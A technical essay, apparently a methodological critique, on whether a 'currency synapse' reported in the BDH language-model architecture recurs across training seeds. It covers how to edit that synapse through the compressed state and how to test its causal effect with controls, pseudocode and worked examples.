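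By this measure, two autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on the much larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Allowing several features to share a partner made almost no difference. This helps with BDH, where pairing 151 million synapses one to one would be impractical.

Features that didn't recur could still have clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.865 out of 1). Its closest partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A clear interpretation is therefore weak evidence that a unit will reappear, and it is the only evidence that the currency synapse is stable.

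Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds with longer training and less with larger autoencoders. Autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty on total activity were also more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features active. BDH uses ReLU without such a penalty, so we can't tell from this finding which group it would resemble.

The features that do recur seem to be the important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information relevant to prediction. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular spellings. But groups of unstable features often covered the same small part of the activation space in every run, although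 each run divided it up differently.

Similarly, one BDH model (A) might have a single currency synapse, while another (B) has separate synapses for the euro, the dollar and other currencies. Matching synapses one at a time would count this as a failure. The tester can instead predict A's currency synapse from a weighted sum of perhaps ten synapses in B, fitting the weights on the first half of the texts and scoring the prediction on the second. If the weighted sum predicts it well but no single synapse does, the concept is stable across seeds but is spread over several synapses in B.

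### Rotated coordinates, and what BDH might avoid

McCann examined a more basic reason why two models can look unrelated internally, which is that their coordinates may differ by a rotation. The main comparison uses nine versions of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. An autoencoder trained on one model's residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, failed on the others. From the third layer onward, its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the coordinates of two models, the same autoencoder reproduced 85% to 99% of the variation.

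Rotation recovered the activity of individual features less well. Correlations between seeds averaged 0.01–0.08 before rotation, depending on the layer, and 0.25–0.44 after it. So the models share a great deal of information once their coordinates are aligned, but a feature defined in one model carries over only roughly to the other. McCann also reports that separately trained autoencoders had closely matching output directions without alignment. This is hard to reconcile with coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation, which should scramble those directions too.

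BDH's neurons should avoid the rotation problem. The residual stream has no preferred axes because the learned matrices that read and write it can absorb any rotation. BDH, however, applies ReLU to each neuron separately. Rotating a sparse, non-negative vector of neuron activations would give it many negative entries, which ReLU would set to zero, changing what the model computes. The only changes that preserve the computation are reordering and rescaling the neurons, and the matching procedure allows for both.

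The compressed state ρ doesn't have this protection, because the learned matrices can rotate the space in which its 256 numbers per neuron are coordinates. The rotation only has to keep the average of those numbers the same so that LayerNorm still works. Testers should therefore compare the rebuilt synapses, not the stored state. Reading synapses directly also removes the instability that Paulo and Belrose measured, since there is no autoencoder to retrain.

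However, fixed axes don't guarantee that the same neurons will form. GPT-2 also applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so its axes are fixed too, yet only 1–4% of its neurons were universal. The best reason to expect a higher share in BDH is its sparsity, since the universal neurons in GPT-2 were the sparse ones. But that is a correlation within one type of model, and it has two possible explanations. Sparsity might make neurons recur, or neurons for simple and frequent patterns might be both sparse and easy to learn.

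### Whether effects replicate

The evidence for the fourth grade is the least encouraging. Besides studying Pythia, McCann trained small two-layer transformers to check nested brackets. Four of them used the input and output weights of a fifth, which made their internal parts easier to compare. Their outputs were nearly identical to the fifth model's. But the effects of ablating each of the fifth model's ten components predicted the effects in the other four with correlations of only 0.52–0.69, so models that do the same task equally well can depend on their parts to different degrees.

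*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) shows more clearly which findings survive a change of seed. Kim trained language models that store context in one stack of layers and predict the next token in another, using two seeds for each main design. Some attention heads in the first stack record which token came before each position. These heads are separate attention units, unlike the groups of neurons called heads in BDH. Kim ablated the three strongest of them and measured the loss on tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text. Kim counted an effect as replicated if it had the same sign in both seeds and its size differed by no more than a factor of 1.5.

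| Design | Rise in loss, seed 1 | Rise in loss, seed 2 | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, 12+12 layers | 0.150 | 0.124 | 1.2 |
| Two-tower, 12+12 layers | 0.072 | 0.118 | 1.6 |
| Two-tower, 6+6 layers | 0.202 | 0.101 | 2.0 |
| Sequential, 6+6 layers | 0.273 | 0.131 | 2.1 |

Ablation did harm in all eight models, but the harm was large enough to meet the rule for size in only one design. Kim also tested whether these heads mattered more for copying than other heads did, by comparing the drop in accuracy with the drops from ablating 100 random sets of three other heads and 100 sets of heads with similar attention patterns. The greater effect of these heads replicated fully only in the 12+12 Sequential design, including a larger version with 327 million parameters. In the other designs, the result depended on the seed or on which heads served as controls. The effect of removing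 an entire layer could vary even more between seeds. Ablating the last storage layer of the 12+12 Sequential model raised the loss by 2.26 with one seed and 0.56 with the other.

The causal claim about a currency synapse is also a claim about specificity, because it compares the synapse with ordinary ones. Kim's results suggest that findings about specificity are the least likely to hold under a new seed, so an intervention on one BDH model would establish little about a model trained from another seed. A tester can use Kim's rule, but should apply it to the difference in damage between removing the currency synapse and removing its controls, not just to the damage from removing the currency synapse.

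### How many seeds are enough

Suppose that five new models all contain a currency synapse. The true rate, meaning the share of all possible training runs that would produce one, could still be well below 100%. The usual lower bound is the rate p at which five successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

```
p⁵ = 0.05
p  = 0.05^(1/5) = 0.55
```

So with one-sided 95% confidence, five out of five shows only that more than 55% of training runs produce the synapse.

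| Models with a currency synapse | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 22% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |

Finding the synapses under all five seeds would justify saying that they "usually" reappear, but not that they "reliably" do. A single failure would leave too little evidence even for "usually". The published result corresponds to the first row, and even that overstates the evidence, because Kosowski and colleagues chose the concept after seeing which concepts came up often in the data.

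Using more text or more synapses can't make up for having too few seeds. Testing 200 concepts in five models would give a good estimate of how coverage varies between concepts, but any claim about training runs would still be based on only five runs. I estimate roughly that training the 38-million-parameter translation model takes about 10¹⁹ operations, or around a day on one current data-centre processor. A university group could therefore afford to train the model with twenty seeds, particularly as the search can run automatically on each model.

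### New seeds and fine-tuned copies

A trained model and its copies count as one seed, even if the copies are trained further on different data. Kosowski and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter model on English and Spanish, copied it, and continued training one copy on French and the other on Portuguese. Both copies inherited the base model's neurons in the same order. If σ(812, 4071) responded to currencies in the base model and still does in both copies, it has persisted through further training twice, but it did not form independently in each model.

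Joining the copies, as Kosowski and colleagues did, could also lead to double counting. The combined model has 49,152 neurons, half from each copy. The model with the reported currency synapse has the same number. An inherited currency synapse would appear twice in the combined model, and counting the two as separate finds would overstate how common such synapses are.

Copies can instead be used to test whether a synapse keeps its meaning as training continues. Because they share the same numbering, the tester can follow a pair of neurons without having to search for it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later stages of training. McCann found much larger changes in the residual stream of one Pythia-70m run. An autoencoder trained on the checkpoint at step 3,000 failed completely at step 143,000, and a rotation repaired most of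 the damage. If a currency synapse kept its role while BDH learned a new language, users could keep monitoring it after an update, whether or not other seeds produce it.

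## How to change one synapse when the model stores a compressed state

A tester can measure selectivity, frequency and stability by recording a model as it runs. To find out whether the currency synapse affects the output, they have to change the synapse and run the model again. This is harder in BDH-GPU because it stores ρ instead of σ, and no single number in ρ is the currency synapse. The tester can still calculate the synapse's contribution to ρ and subtract it.

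### The edit formula

Leaving LayerNorm aside, ρ = Eσ, so column j of ρ is a weighted sum of the columns of E:

```
ρ(·,j) = Σ over i of  σ(i,j) · E(·,i)
```

Every neuron i has its own column of 256 learned numbers in E, and σ(i,j) sets how much of that column goes into the sum. To remove the synapse, the tester takes its share out again:

```
ρ(·,j)  ←  ρ(·,j) − σ(i,j) · E(·,i)
```

To set the synapse to another value v, they subtract (σ(i,j) − v) · E(·,i). The value of σ(i,j) comes from the neurons' recorded activity, as in the earlier tests.

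On a fixed text, the tester can calculate σ(i,j) from an ordinary run, because the edit doesn't change what the model writes to the edited state. A change to the state at layer 5 affects y at layer 5 and everything in later layers, but what the model writes to the layer-5 state depends only on earlier layers. If the model is generating its own text, an edit may change the next byte and therefore all later activity, so the tester has to update σ(i,j) as the run proceeds.

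### From the synapse to the output

When the model reads its state, it multiplies column j by x(j). Removing the synapse therefore changes the read-out by

```
− x(j) · σ(i,j) · E(·,i)
```

Editing the synapse has no effect while neuron j is silent, so an edit made after "British Pound" changes nothing until j fires again, which could be several sentences later.

The read-out then passes through LayerNorm, the learned matrix D_y, a threshold and a gate. Without LayerNorm, the input to neuron k's threshold changes by −x(j) · σ(i,j) times the product of row k of D_y and column i of E. This row-column product is the strength of a learned connection from i to k, so one synapse can influence many neurons.

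Suppose that the row of D_y is (0.5, −0.2), the column of E is (1, 1), σ(i,j) is 1 and x(j) is 2. The input changes by −2 × 0.3 = −0.6. The effect on y(k) depends on the rest of neuron k's input and on x(k):

| Input before | Input after | x(k) | y(k) before | y(k) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

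In the third row the neuron was already below its threshold, and in the last row the gate was closed. Any remaining change in y affects the later layers, including what they write to their own states, and finally the predicted byte.

LayerNorm complicates this by rescaling the whole read-out to a standard size, which undoes any edit that shortens the read-out without changing its direction. For example, halving every synapse in a head would leave the model's output unchanged. Rescaling also limits the effect of raising a synapse, because the normalised read-out can only get closer to the pattern in neuron i's column of E, however large the synapse becomes.

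The effect of a single synapse is likely to be very small. Suppose that 1,640 neurons are active in y and 1,640 in x, all equally strongly, that the state holds one earlier token, and that the current token activates the same neurons in x. Neuron j then supplies 1/1,640 of the match between the two tokens. Neuron i supplies one of the 1,640 columns of E that make up the stored value. If those columns point in unrelated directions, their sum is about √1,640 = 40 times as long as any one of them:

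```
one synapse:              1/1,640 × 1/40            =  about 1 part in 66,000
a block of 40 × 40:      40/1,640 × √(40/1,640)     =  about 1 part in 260
```

The currency neurons may fire far more strongly than average when a currency appears in the text, which would increase both figures. But unless the currency synapse is exceptionally strong, removing it alone should barely change the read-out, even if the model makes good use of the group it belongs to.

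### Correcting for normalisation

BDH-GPU also applies LayerNorm before it writes to the state. The rebuilt σ leaves this step out, so the simple edit formula is inexact.

The tester can correct this by logging s, the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, at every token. With plain damping by a factor of u per token, the corrected synapse and edit are:

```
σ̂(i,j)  =  Σ over τ < t of  y[τ,l−1](i) · x[τ,l](j) · u^(t−τ) / s[τ]
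ρ(·,j)   ←  ρ(·,j) − σ̂(i,j) · ( E(·,i) − its average )
```

Subtracting the column's average matches the other half of LayerNorm, which sets the mean of each stored value to zero. To see the effect of dividing by s, suppose a synapse grows by 2 at a token with s = 4 and by 2 again at a token with s = 1, with no damping. The uncorrected value is 4, but the model stored 2/4 + 2/1 = 2.5. The simple formula would therefore subtract 60% too much, making the synapse negative instead of zero.

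With the correction, the shares of all the neurons i add up to the stored column, apart from rounding. The edit keeps s fixed because changing s would affect more than one synapse. If neuron i had been silent, s would have been slightly different, and so would everything else the token wrote.

The code that Pathway (2025) released normalises E·y, adds the vector from the previous layer, normalises the sum and uses the result as the stored value, so the tester has to divide by both scales. The sum also includes neuron i's activity from earlier layers, so the edit removes only what i contributed in the layer just before.

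The released code doesn't compute ρ. It compares x at the current token with x at every earlier token and uses the scores to weight the stored values, which gives the same result. A tester using this code can instead subtract the synapse's contribution from the attention step's output.

### What rotation does to an entry

With the RoPE rotation, which turns neurons in pairs, a synapse doesn't stay in one entry. In Pathway's code, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/65,536 of a radian. Suppose that neurons i and j write 1 to an empty state while j's partner is silent:

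| Turn since the write | Entry for j | Entry for the partner | Tokens needed, fastest pair | Middle pair | Slowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quarter | 0 | −1 | 1.6 | 400 | 103,000 |
| Half | −1 | 0 | 3.1 | 800 | 206,000 |
| Full | 1 | 0 | 6.3 | 1,600 | 412,000 |

(The partner's signs are reversed if j is the second neuron of the pair.)

If the tester deletes σ(i,j) after a quarter turn, they remove nothing, because the whole record is in the partner's entry. After an eighth of a turn, the deletion removes only part of the record, and the rest soon rotates back into column j. This rotation hardly matters over a few sentences when the pair rotates slowly, but when it rotates fast, a single deletion has no clear meaning.

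A better edit is to track the products y(i)·x(j) as they rotate and subtract their current share from both columns. This removes what the model stored when i and j fired together, while keeping what it stored when i fired with j's partner. This edit differs from holding one matrix entry at zero, so a report of the experiment should state which edit the tester made.

### Different synapses, the same stored state

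So far, the tester has calculated σ(i,j) from the activity of the neurons. They could not have found it by examining ρ, because different sets of synapses can produce the same ρ. Take three neurons whose columns of E are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and compare two possible sets of synapses onto neuron j:

```
only neuron 3, strength 1:         1·(1,1)            = (1,1)
neurons 1 and 2, strength 1 each:  1·(1,0) + 1·(0,1)  = (1,1)
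```

The stored column is the same in both cases, so the model uses it in the same way. Subtracting (1,1) removes neuron 3's synapse in the first case and the other two synapses in the second. Strengths of a, a and 1 − a also give (1,1) for any a.

In the single-head form of the 25-million-parameter model, a column of σ has 32,768 entries and the corresponding column of ρ has 256. If the 256 rows of E are linearly independent, the entries of σ can change in 32,768 − 256 = 32,512 independent directions without changing ρ. This number is the same with four heads, because all heads in the released code share the same stored values and neuron i can belong to any of them. If the tester considers only synapses within one head, each column still has 8,192 − 256 = 7,936 such directions.

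Choosing the smallest set of synapses that explains ρ would select neuron 3 alone in the three-neuron example, but in the model it would give the wrong synapses after just one token. A single token with 5% of neurons active in y puts about 1,640 synapses into the column. By Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result in geometry, some set of at most 256 non-negative synapses gives exactly the same 256 numbers.

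### Whether the edited synapse is real

It is therefore unclear whether an experiment on "the currency synapse" tests anything that exists in BDH-GPU. One defence is that σ can be rebuilt from the neurons' activity, so nobody needs to infer it from ρ. The rebuilt σ is a true record of which neurons fired together, and only one such record fits a given run. Subtracting σ̂(i,j) also has a definite meaning, because it gives the state the model would have had if it had left the product of i and j out of every write. Pathway describes the graph of synapses as never held in memory "yet recoverable for analysis", which is correct if the analyst has the neurons' activity as well as the state.

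The objection is that BDH-GPU reads 256 numbers in which the currency synapse is mixed with thousands of others, rather than reading each synapse separately. If removing the synapse harms the output, removing any other combination of synapses that changes those 256 numbers in the same way would do the same harm. The experiment would show that the model uses the information stored when i and j fired together, but not that the synapse is a separate part of its memory.

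In the general graph version of BDH, each synapse is a stored variable with its own value. Kosowski and colleagues show that this version can reproduce BDH-GPU in more than one way if LayerNorm is left out. If every pair of neurons has a synapse, the graph stores σ itself. Their proof also gives a much smaller graph, in which every stored synapse involves one of a fixed set of 2d neurons. With d = 256, that set has 512 neurons and the graph has 16.8 million synapses, compared with 1.07 billion in the full graph. The contribution of the original currency synapse would generally be spread over 256 synapses in the smaller graph, because each number in neuron i's column of E has its own place there. Two networks could therefore compute the same thing even if only one had a currency synapse.

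Kosowski and colleagues also mention an approximate alternative that keeps a sample of the original synapses and drops the rest. A currency synapse might survive in such a graph, and deleting it would then simply mean deleting a stored number. However, all their experiments use BDH-GPU, an architecture they could train on graphics processors. They say this choice made training and analysis 100 to 100,000 times more cost- and time-effective than alternatives they could train only on ordinary processors. On the paper's discussion page, they apparently recommend training BDH-GPU first and analysing σ afterwards.

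I think the edit is worth making, provided that the conclusion is only about the record of i and j firing together. BDH-GPU does store a column of ρ for each neuron, and a tester can clear the 256 numbers in neuron j's column without rebuilding anything (with rotation, they would clear the partner's column too). If clearing the column harms the model's performance on text about currencies but removing σ(i,j) doesn't, the memory attached to neuron j matters, but the link from i may not.

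### Choosing an intervention

Removing a synapse is only one of several useful changes:

| Intervention | What the tester does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one synapse | Subtract its share of the state | Whether the model needs this pair's record |
| Remove a group | Subtract the shares of all synapses that respond to the concept | Whether the model needs the information they hold together |
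| Block a write | Leave out y(i)·x(j) at one token, such as the end of "pound" | Whether that particular mention affects later text |
| Replace the value | Use the synapse's value from another text | Whether the output depends on what this text stored |
| Raise the value | Add a multiple of neuron i's column of E to column j | Whether the synapse can produce an effect by itself |
| Silence a neuron | Set y(i) or x(j) to zero | Whether the neuron matters by any route |

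Zero is a natural ablation value for most synapses. Every synapse starts at zero, and a selective one should stay near zero in most texts, so setting it to zero is less likely to put the model in an unfamiliar condition than removing a unit that is always active.

Removing one synapse can miss an effect because other parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found such compensation in a language model similar to DeepMind's Chinchilla. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer's effect on the output grew substantially. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might have taught it to cope with missing parts. In BDH, the same two neurons have a synapse at every layer, and x carries over between layers, so a group removal should include the pair's synapses at other layers. If removing the group has an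 effect but removing one synapse doesn't, the concept is stored in the group.

Blocking a write gives more precise control over timing than removing a synapse for the whole text, which also changes how the model processes the source sentence. In a translation test, the tester could let the model read "British Pound" normally and subtract the synapse just before the translation starts. Any effect would then come from the change to what the model remembered.

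Replacing a synapse's value with one from another text keeps it within its normal range. *The Hydra Effect* tested this kind of replacement on whole layers and found that it reduced a layer's direct effect to about zero on average. The results varied considerably between replacements, so a tester needs a reasonably large sample. For a currency synapse, the most informative replacement may come from a text about a different currency. A synapse that represents currencies in general should have similar values for pounds and dollars, so swapping them should change little. If the swap makes the model start to write "dollar" instead of "pound", the synapse must hold something more specific.

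Raising a synapse's value tests whether the synapse is enough to produce an effect, while removing the value tests whether the effect depends on the synapse. The raised value should stay within the range the synapse reaches on ordinary text. Far above that range, neuron i's column dominates the read-out, and almost any neuron's column might then change the output.

Silencing a neuron has much wider effects than removing one synapse. Setting y(i) to zero stops neuron i from writing to any of its synapses and from directly influencing x in the next layer. Setting x(j) to zero stops neuron j from writing or reading, and closes its gate. If silencing i does great harm but removing σ(i,j) does none, the neuron matters for some reason other than that synapse. To narrow down the reason, the tester can remove i from everything the model writes to the state while keeping its direct influence on the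 next layer.

Behavioural tests change the text rather than the state. *BDH-CQ* (2026), which describes a newer BDH model with an iterative reasoning process, uses controlled puzzles to test which concepts the model can learn from demonstrations. Such results can show that a model has learned a concept, but not which synapses hold it.

### Pseudocode and checks

The pseudocode below removes everything that neurons i and j have written together at layer l, following the equations of BDH-GPU. Neuron p is j's rotation partner, w is the angle in radians that j and p rotate per token, and u is the damping factor (1 if there is no damping). The vector a is the attention result for j's head before LayerNorm.

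```
e = E(·,i) − average of E(·,i)
A = 0                              # the pair's share of column j
B = 0                              # its share of column p

for each token, at layer l:
    r = A·x(j) + B·x(p)            # what this token reads from the pair
    a = a − r·e                    # the edit
    finish layer l and the later layers using the new a

    A = A + y_before(i)·x(j) / s   # y_before is y at layer l−1, s its scale
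    A, B = u·(A·cos w + B·sin w),  u·(B·cos w − A·sin w)
```

The last line updates A and B simultaneously from their old values. It assumes that j is the first neuron of its pair; if j is the second, the signs in front of the sines swap. Setting w to zero gives plain damping. To remove a group of synapses, the tester keeps a separate A and B for each one and subtracts all their contributions from a.

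Mistakes in the signs or the scale would still change the output and could look like a result, so the tester should check the edit first:

1. Run the code with r set to zero. The output should be the same as in an ordinary run.
2. On a short text, calculate A·e for every neuron i and add up the results. For this check only, also add y_before(i)·x(p)/s to B at every token, before the rotation, because what p writes rotates into column j. The total should then equal column j of ρ. In the released code, it will differ by whatever the stored values contain from earlier layers and from the token itself.
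3. On the same text, run a version that stores ρ and leave out the product of i and j at every write, keeping s fixed. The output should match that of the edit.
4. Confirm that nothing changes in the layers below l, and that a stays the same at any token where j and p are both silent.
5. Record how much y changes at layer l. If it hardly changes at all, the lack of an effect on the output shows only that the edit was too weak to matter there.

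The run should use 32-bit numbers. Many people run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding would usually erase a change of 1 part in 66,000, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the synapse has no effect.

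## Judging whether a selective synapse affects the output

A tester can find out whether the model uses the currency synapse by removing it and checking whether the output changes. High selectivity isn't enough to show this, since a synapse can track a concept without affecting the output, just as an odometer tracks distance without affecting a car's speed. BDH probably contains many such synapses, because its update rule adds to σ(i,j) whenever neurons i and j fire together, whether or not the change later affects the output.

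### Selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the selectivity of units in image classifiers with their importance to the output. They gave each unit a selectivity index, which is 1 if the unit is active for only one class of image and 0 if it responds equally to all. They then set the unit's activity to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to the rise in loss, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a larger network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so silencing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers.

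This experiment measured the loss over all classes, which can hide the effect of a specialised unit. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) cites a 2018 finding by Zhou and colleagues that removing class-selective units could lower accuracy on specific classes and raise it on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. A currency synapse would be even easier to miss. If one word in 1,000 names a currency, and removing the synapse halves the probability the model gives the correct name, the average loss per word rises by only 0.0007.

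A 2026 experiment on a small artificial network, whose true features were known in advance, found a similar gap for sparse autoencoders. In a deliberately weak autoencoder, 22 features pointed in nearly the same direction as a true feature, but 17 of them were never active when that true feature appeared on its own. In the best autoencoder, only 2 of 22 were never active in this test. A close match in direction was therefore some evidence of a causal role, but its strength depended on the quality of the autoencoder.

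A unit can also be important without representing any concept. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Removing 7,000 other very large weights left it at 69.2%. Without this "super weight", the model favours common words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Testing only sentences about the seasons might therefore lead to the false conclusion that the weight represents winter.

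### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A synapse can affect the output in three senses. It is necessary if removing it makes the model worse at handling currencies. It is sufficient if raising it makes the model favour currency words where it otherwise wouldn't. It is specific if these effects are mostly confined to currencies. A synapse can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the super weight is necessary for almost everything the model does, so it isn't specific to any concept.

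Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tested the effects of zeroing and doubling the activity of neurons in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. For each of 27,738 facts, such as the capital of Ireland, they identified the neurons that contributed most to the correct answer, about four on average. Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. When they instead picked neurons for being highly active, zeroing lowered the probability by 1.5% and doubling lowered it by 1.3%.

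The method of selection explains part of this contrast. Dai and colleagues chose their neurons by estimating each one's influence on the answer, so they were likely to affect it when tested. Kosowski and colleagues chose the currency synapse for its activity, which doesn't show that it affects the output. The comparison isn't exact, because the highly active neurons in BERT responded about equally to relevant and random text, whereas the currency synapse is selective.

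*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that such effects can have little influence on which word a model prefers. The paper identifies one neuron in BERT associated with singular words such as "this" and another associated with plural words such as "these". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely, but it rarely changed which form the model preferred. In the most affected set of sentences, the share in which the model preferred the correct form fell from 100% to 94.8%.

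Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, which is not plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge. A test of a currency synapse should therefore also measure the probabilities of words that often appear near currencies, such as "bank" and "budget". If these fall as much as the probability of "pound", the synapse affects financial vocabulary in general.

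### Test sentences and scoring

Translation provides a natural test, because the model has to carry the currency from the source sentence to the output. The tester could write 200 sentence frames and fill each in three ways:

| Filling | English source | Correct French |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | The report mentions the pound twice. | Le rapport mentionne la **livre** deux fois. |
| Country | The report mentions Germany twice. | Le rapport mentionne l'**Allemagne** deux fois. |
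| Ordinary word | The report mentions the bridge twice. | Le rapport mentionne le **pont** deux fois. |

The currency should have different names in the two languages, so that the model can't copy its letters. Some sentences about the dollar are still useful, because a synapse that carries meaning should matter more for "livre" than for "dollar".

For each sentence, the tester proceeds as follows:

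1. Let the model read the English sentence normally, starting with an empty memory.
2. Subtract the synapse's contribution from the state just before the translation begins, correcting for normalisation and rotation.
3. Feed in the correct translation up to the target word.
4. Add up the log-probabilities of the word's bytes and of the space after it.
5. Repeat without the edit and take the difference.

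The result is a change in natural log-probability. A change of −0.69 means the edit halved the probability of the right word, and a change of −0.01 means the edit lowered that probability by 1%. This measure detects effects too small to change the translation, but the tester should also report how often the model's most probable word changes.

The tester can also find out what kind of information the synapse provides, by splitting the probability of the right word into two factors:

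```
p(livre) = p(any currency name) × p(livre, given a currency name)

before the edit:   0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40
after the edit:    0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20
```

To estimate the first factor, the tester scores a list of perhaps 30 currency names and adds up their probabilities. Including the space after each name keeps "euro" and "euros" separate. In this example, the model becomes less likely to name any currency, but chooses among them as well as before. A synapse that responds equally to all currencies should have roughly this effect, since its value is the same for pounds as for dollars. If the second factor falls instead, the synapse also carries information about which currency the text mentioned.

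Testing for sufficiency requires unfinished sentences that could continue in several ways. For example, "The price was fixed in" could continue with "euros", "Brussels" or "March". The tester raises the synapse to the value it normally has after a currency mention and checks whether currency names gain more probability than places or months.

### Controls for the edit

Any edit might change the output a little, so the tester needs to compare the effect with the effects of similar edits.

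| Control | What it keeps the same | What an equally large effect would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Remove random synapses of equal strength | The size of the change | Losing any stored record has this effect |
| Remove synapses that share neuron i | The direction of the change | What neuron i adds matters, whichever neuron retrieves it |
| Remove synapses that share neuron j | The times when the model reads the synapse | Anything retrieved through neuron j matters |
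| Make an equally large edit in a random direction | The size and timing of the change | The model is reacting to the disturbance itself |

Equal strength has to mean that removing either synapse causes an equally large change when the model predicts the target word. With plain damping, the size of this change depends on the synapse's value multiplied by x(j), and on the length of neuron i's column of E. For most random synapses, neuron j is silent at that moment, so removing them would do nothing. Almost any active synapse, not just the currency synapse, would look special compared with those.

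Weights matched for size aren't necessarily equally important. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and all five models broke down. In five other models, removing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect.

The random-direction control is a fairly weak test, because the model learned to respond to the columns of E and an arbitrary direction will often affect the output less. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) uses this control when removing a direction from a transformer's internal state, and varies the strength of the removal from zero to full. It passes the edited state directly to the output step without rerunning the rest of the transformer. For BDH, the tester should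 rerun the later layers, because they might amplify the change or compensate for it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They are average changes in log-probability, in thousandths, so −3.0 means the right word became 0.3% less likely.

| Edit (all results invented) | Currency names | Country names | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the currency synapse | −3.0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
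| Remove a random synapse of equal strength | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Remove a synapse sharing neuron i | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Remove a synapse sharing neuron j | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Random direction, equal size | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Remove all 1,600 currency synapses | −700 | −40 | −10 |
| Remove 1,600 random synapses of equal strength | −60 | −50 | −40 |

Removing the currency synapse harms currency names 15 times as much as removing a random synapse. To measure specificity, the tester subtracts the harm to country names, which leaves 2.6 for the currency synapse and zero for the random ones. The same calculation gives 0.8 for synapses sharing neuron j, so almost a third of the specific effect may come from retrieving anything through neuron j rather than from this particular synapse.

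The effect is real in this example but has no practical importance, because a 0.3% change in probability would almost never alter a translation. Removing the whole group halves the probability of the right currency name but lowers the probability of country names by only 4%. The currency synapse accounts for about 0.4% of the group's effect, so controlling how the model handles currencies would require editing the group.

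The average of −3.0 also needs an error estimate. If the effect has a standard deviation of 10 across the 200 sentences, the standard error of the average is 10/√200 = 0.7, and the 95% interval runs from about −4.4 to −1.6. The tester should also compare the currency synapse with each random synapse, not just with their average. A synapse no different from 200 random ones would have a 1 in 201 chance of doing more specific harm than all of them.

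### When removing the synapse changes nothing

If editing a synapse does no more harm than editing its controls, the model may not use that synapse. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should check whether neuron j was active when the model made the prediction being tested, because the edit has no effect while j is inactive. In the sample passages from Kosowski and colleagues, the synapse's value jumps after currency words. If j fires only after the model has read a currency name, it will be inactive when the model predicts "livre", and the synapse could help predict only what comes next, such as "sterling" in "livre sterling".

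The tester should therefore record x(j) just before and during each target word, along with the activity of j's partner if the model uses rotation. They should also report the share of sentences in which either neuron was active and score the words that follow the currency name.

The edit may also be too small to have a detectable effect. To check, the tester can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the attention result would reduce the right word's probability fastest. An edit of the same size in that direction shows the largest reduction that any small edit of this size could cause. The attention result has 256 numbers per head, so an edit in a random direction typically has about 1/√256, or one-sixteenth, of the maximum effect. If the maximum is 20 in the units of the table, a currency synapse with an effect of 1 does no more than a random edit typically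 would. If the maximum is only 0.1, the test couldn't have detected an effect from any synapse of this strength.

Other synapses might hold the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites this redundancy as one reason removing single units can mislead, and the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states that single-direction ablation "Is Not a Necessity Test". After removing the currency synapse, the tester can train a new linear probe on the remaining state. If the probe still detects currencies, the model may too. Removing all the synapses that hold this information then tests whether the model relies on any of them.

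BDH's current activity, x and y, could also carry the information held in the synapses, and an edit to the state would leave some of that activity intact. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) examines this problem in Mamba models, language models with a fixed-size recurrent state, by editing internal values to change which concept a model reported. With joint edits to the state and the residual stream, success rose from 114 to 333 of 335 trials on Mamba-2, and from 130 to 621 of 621 trials on a Nemotron model.

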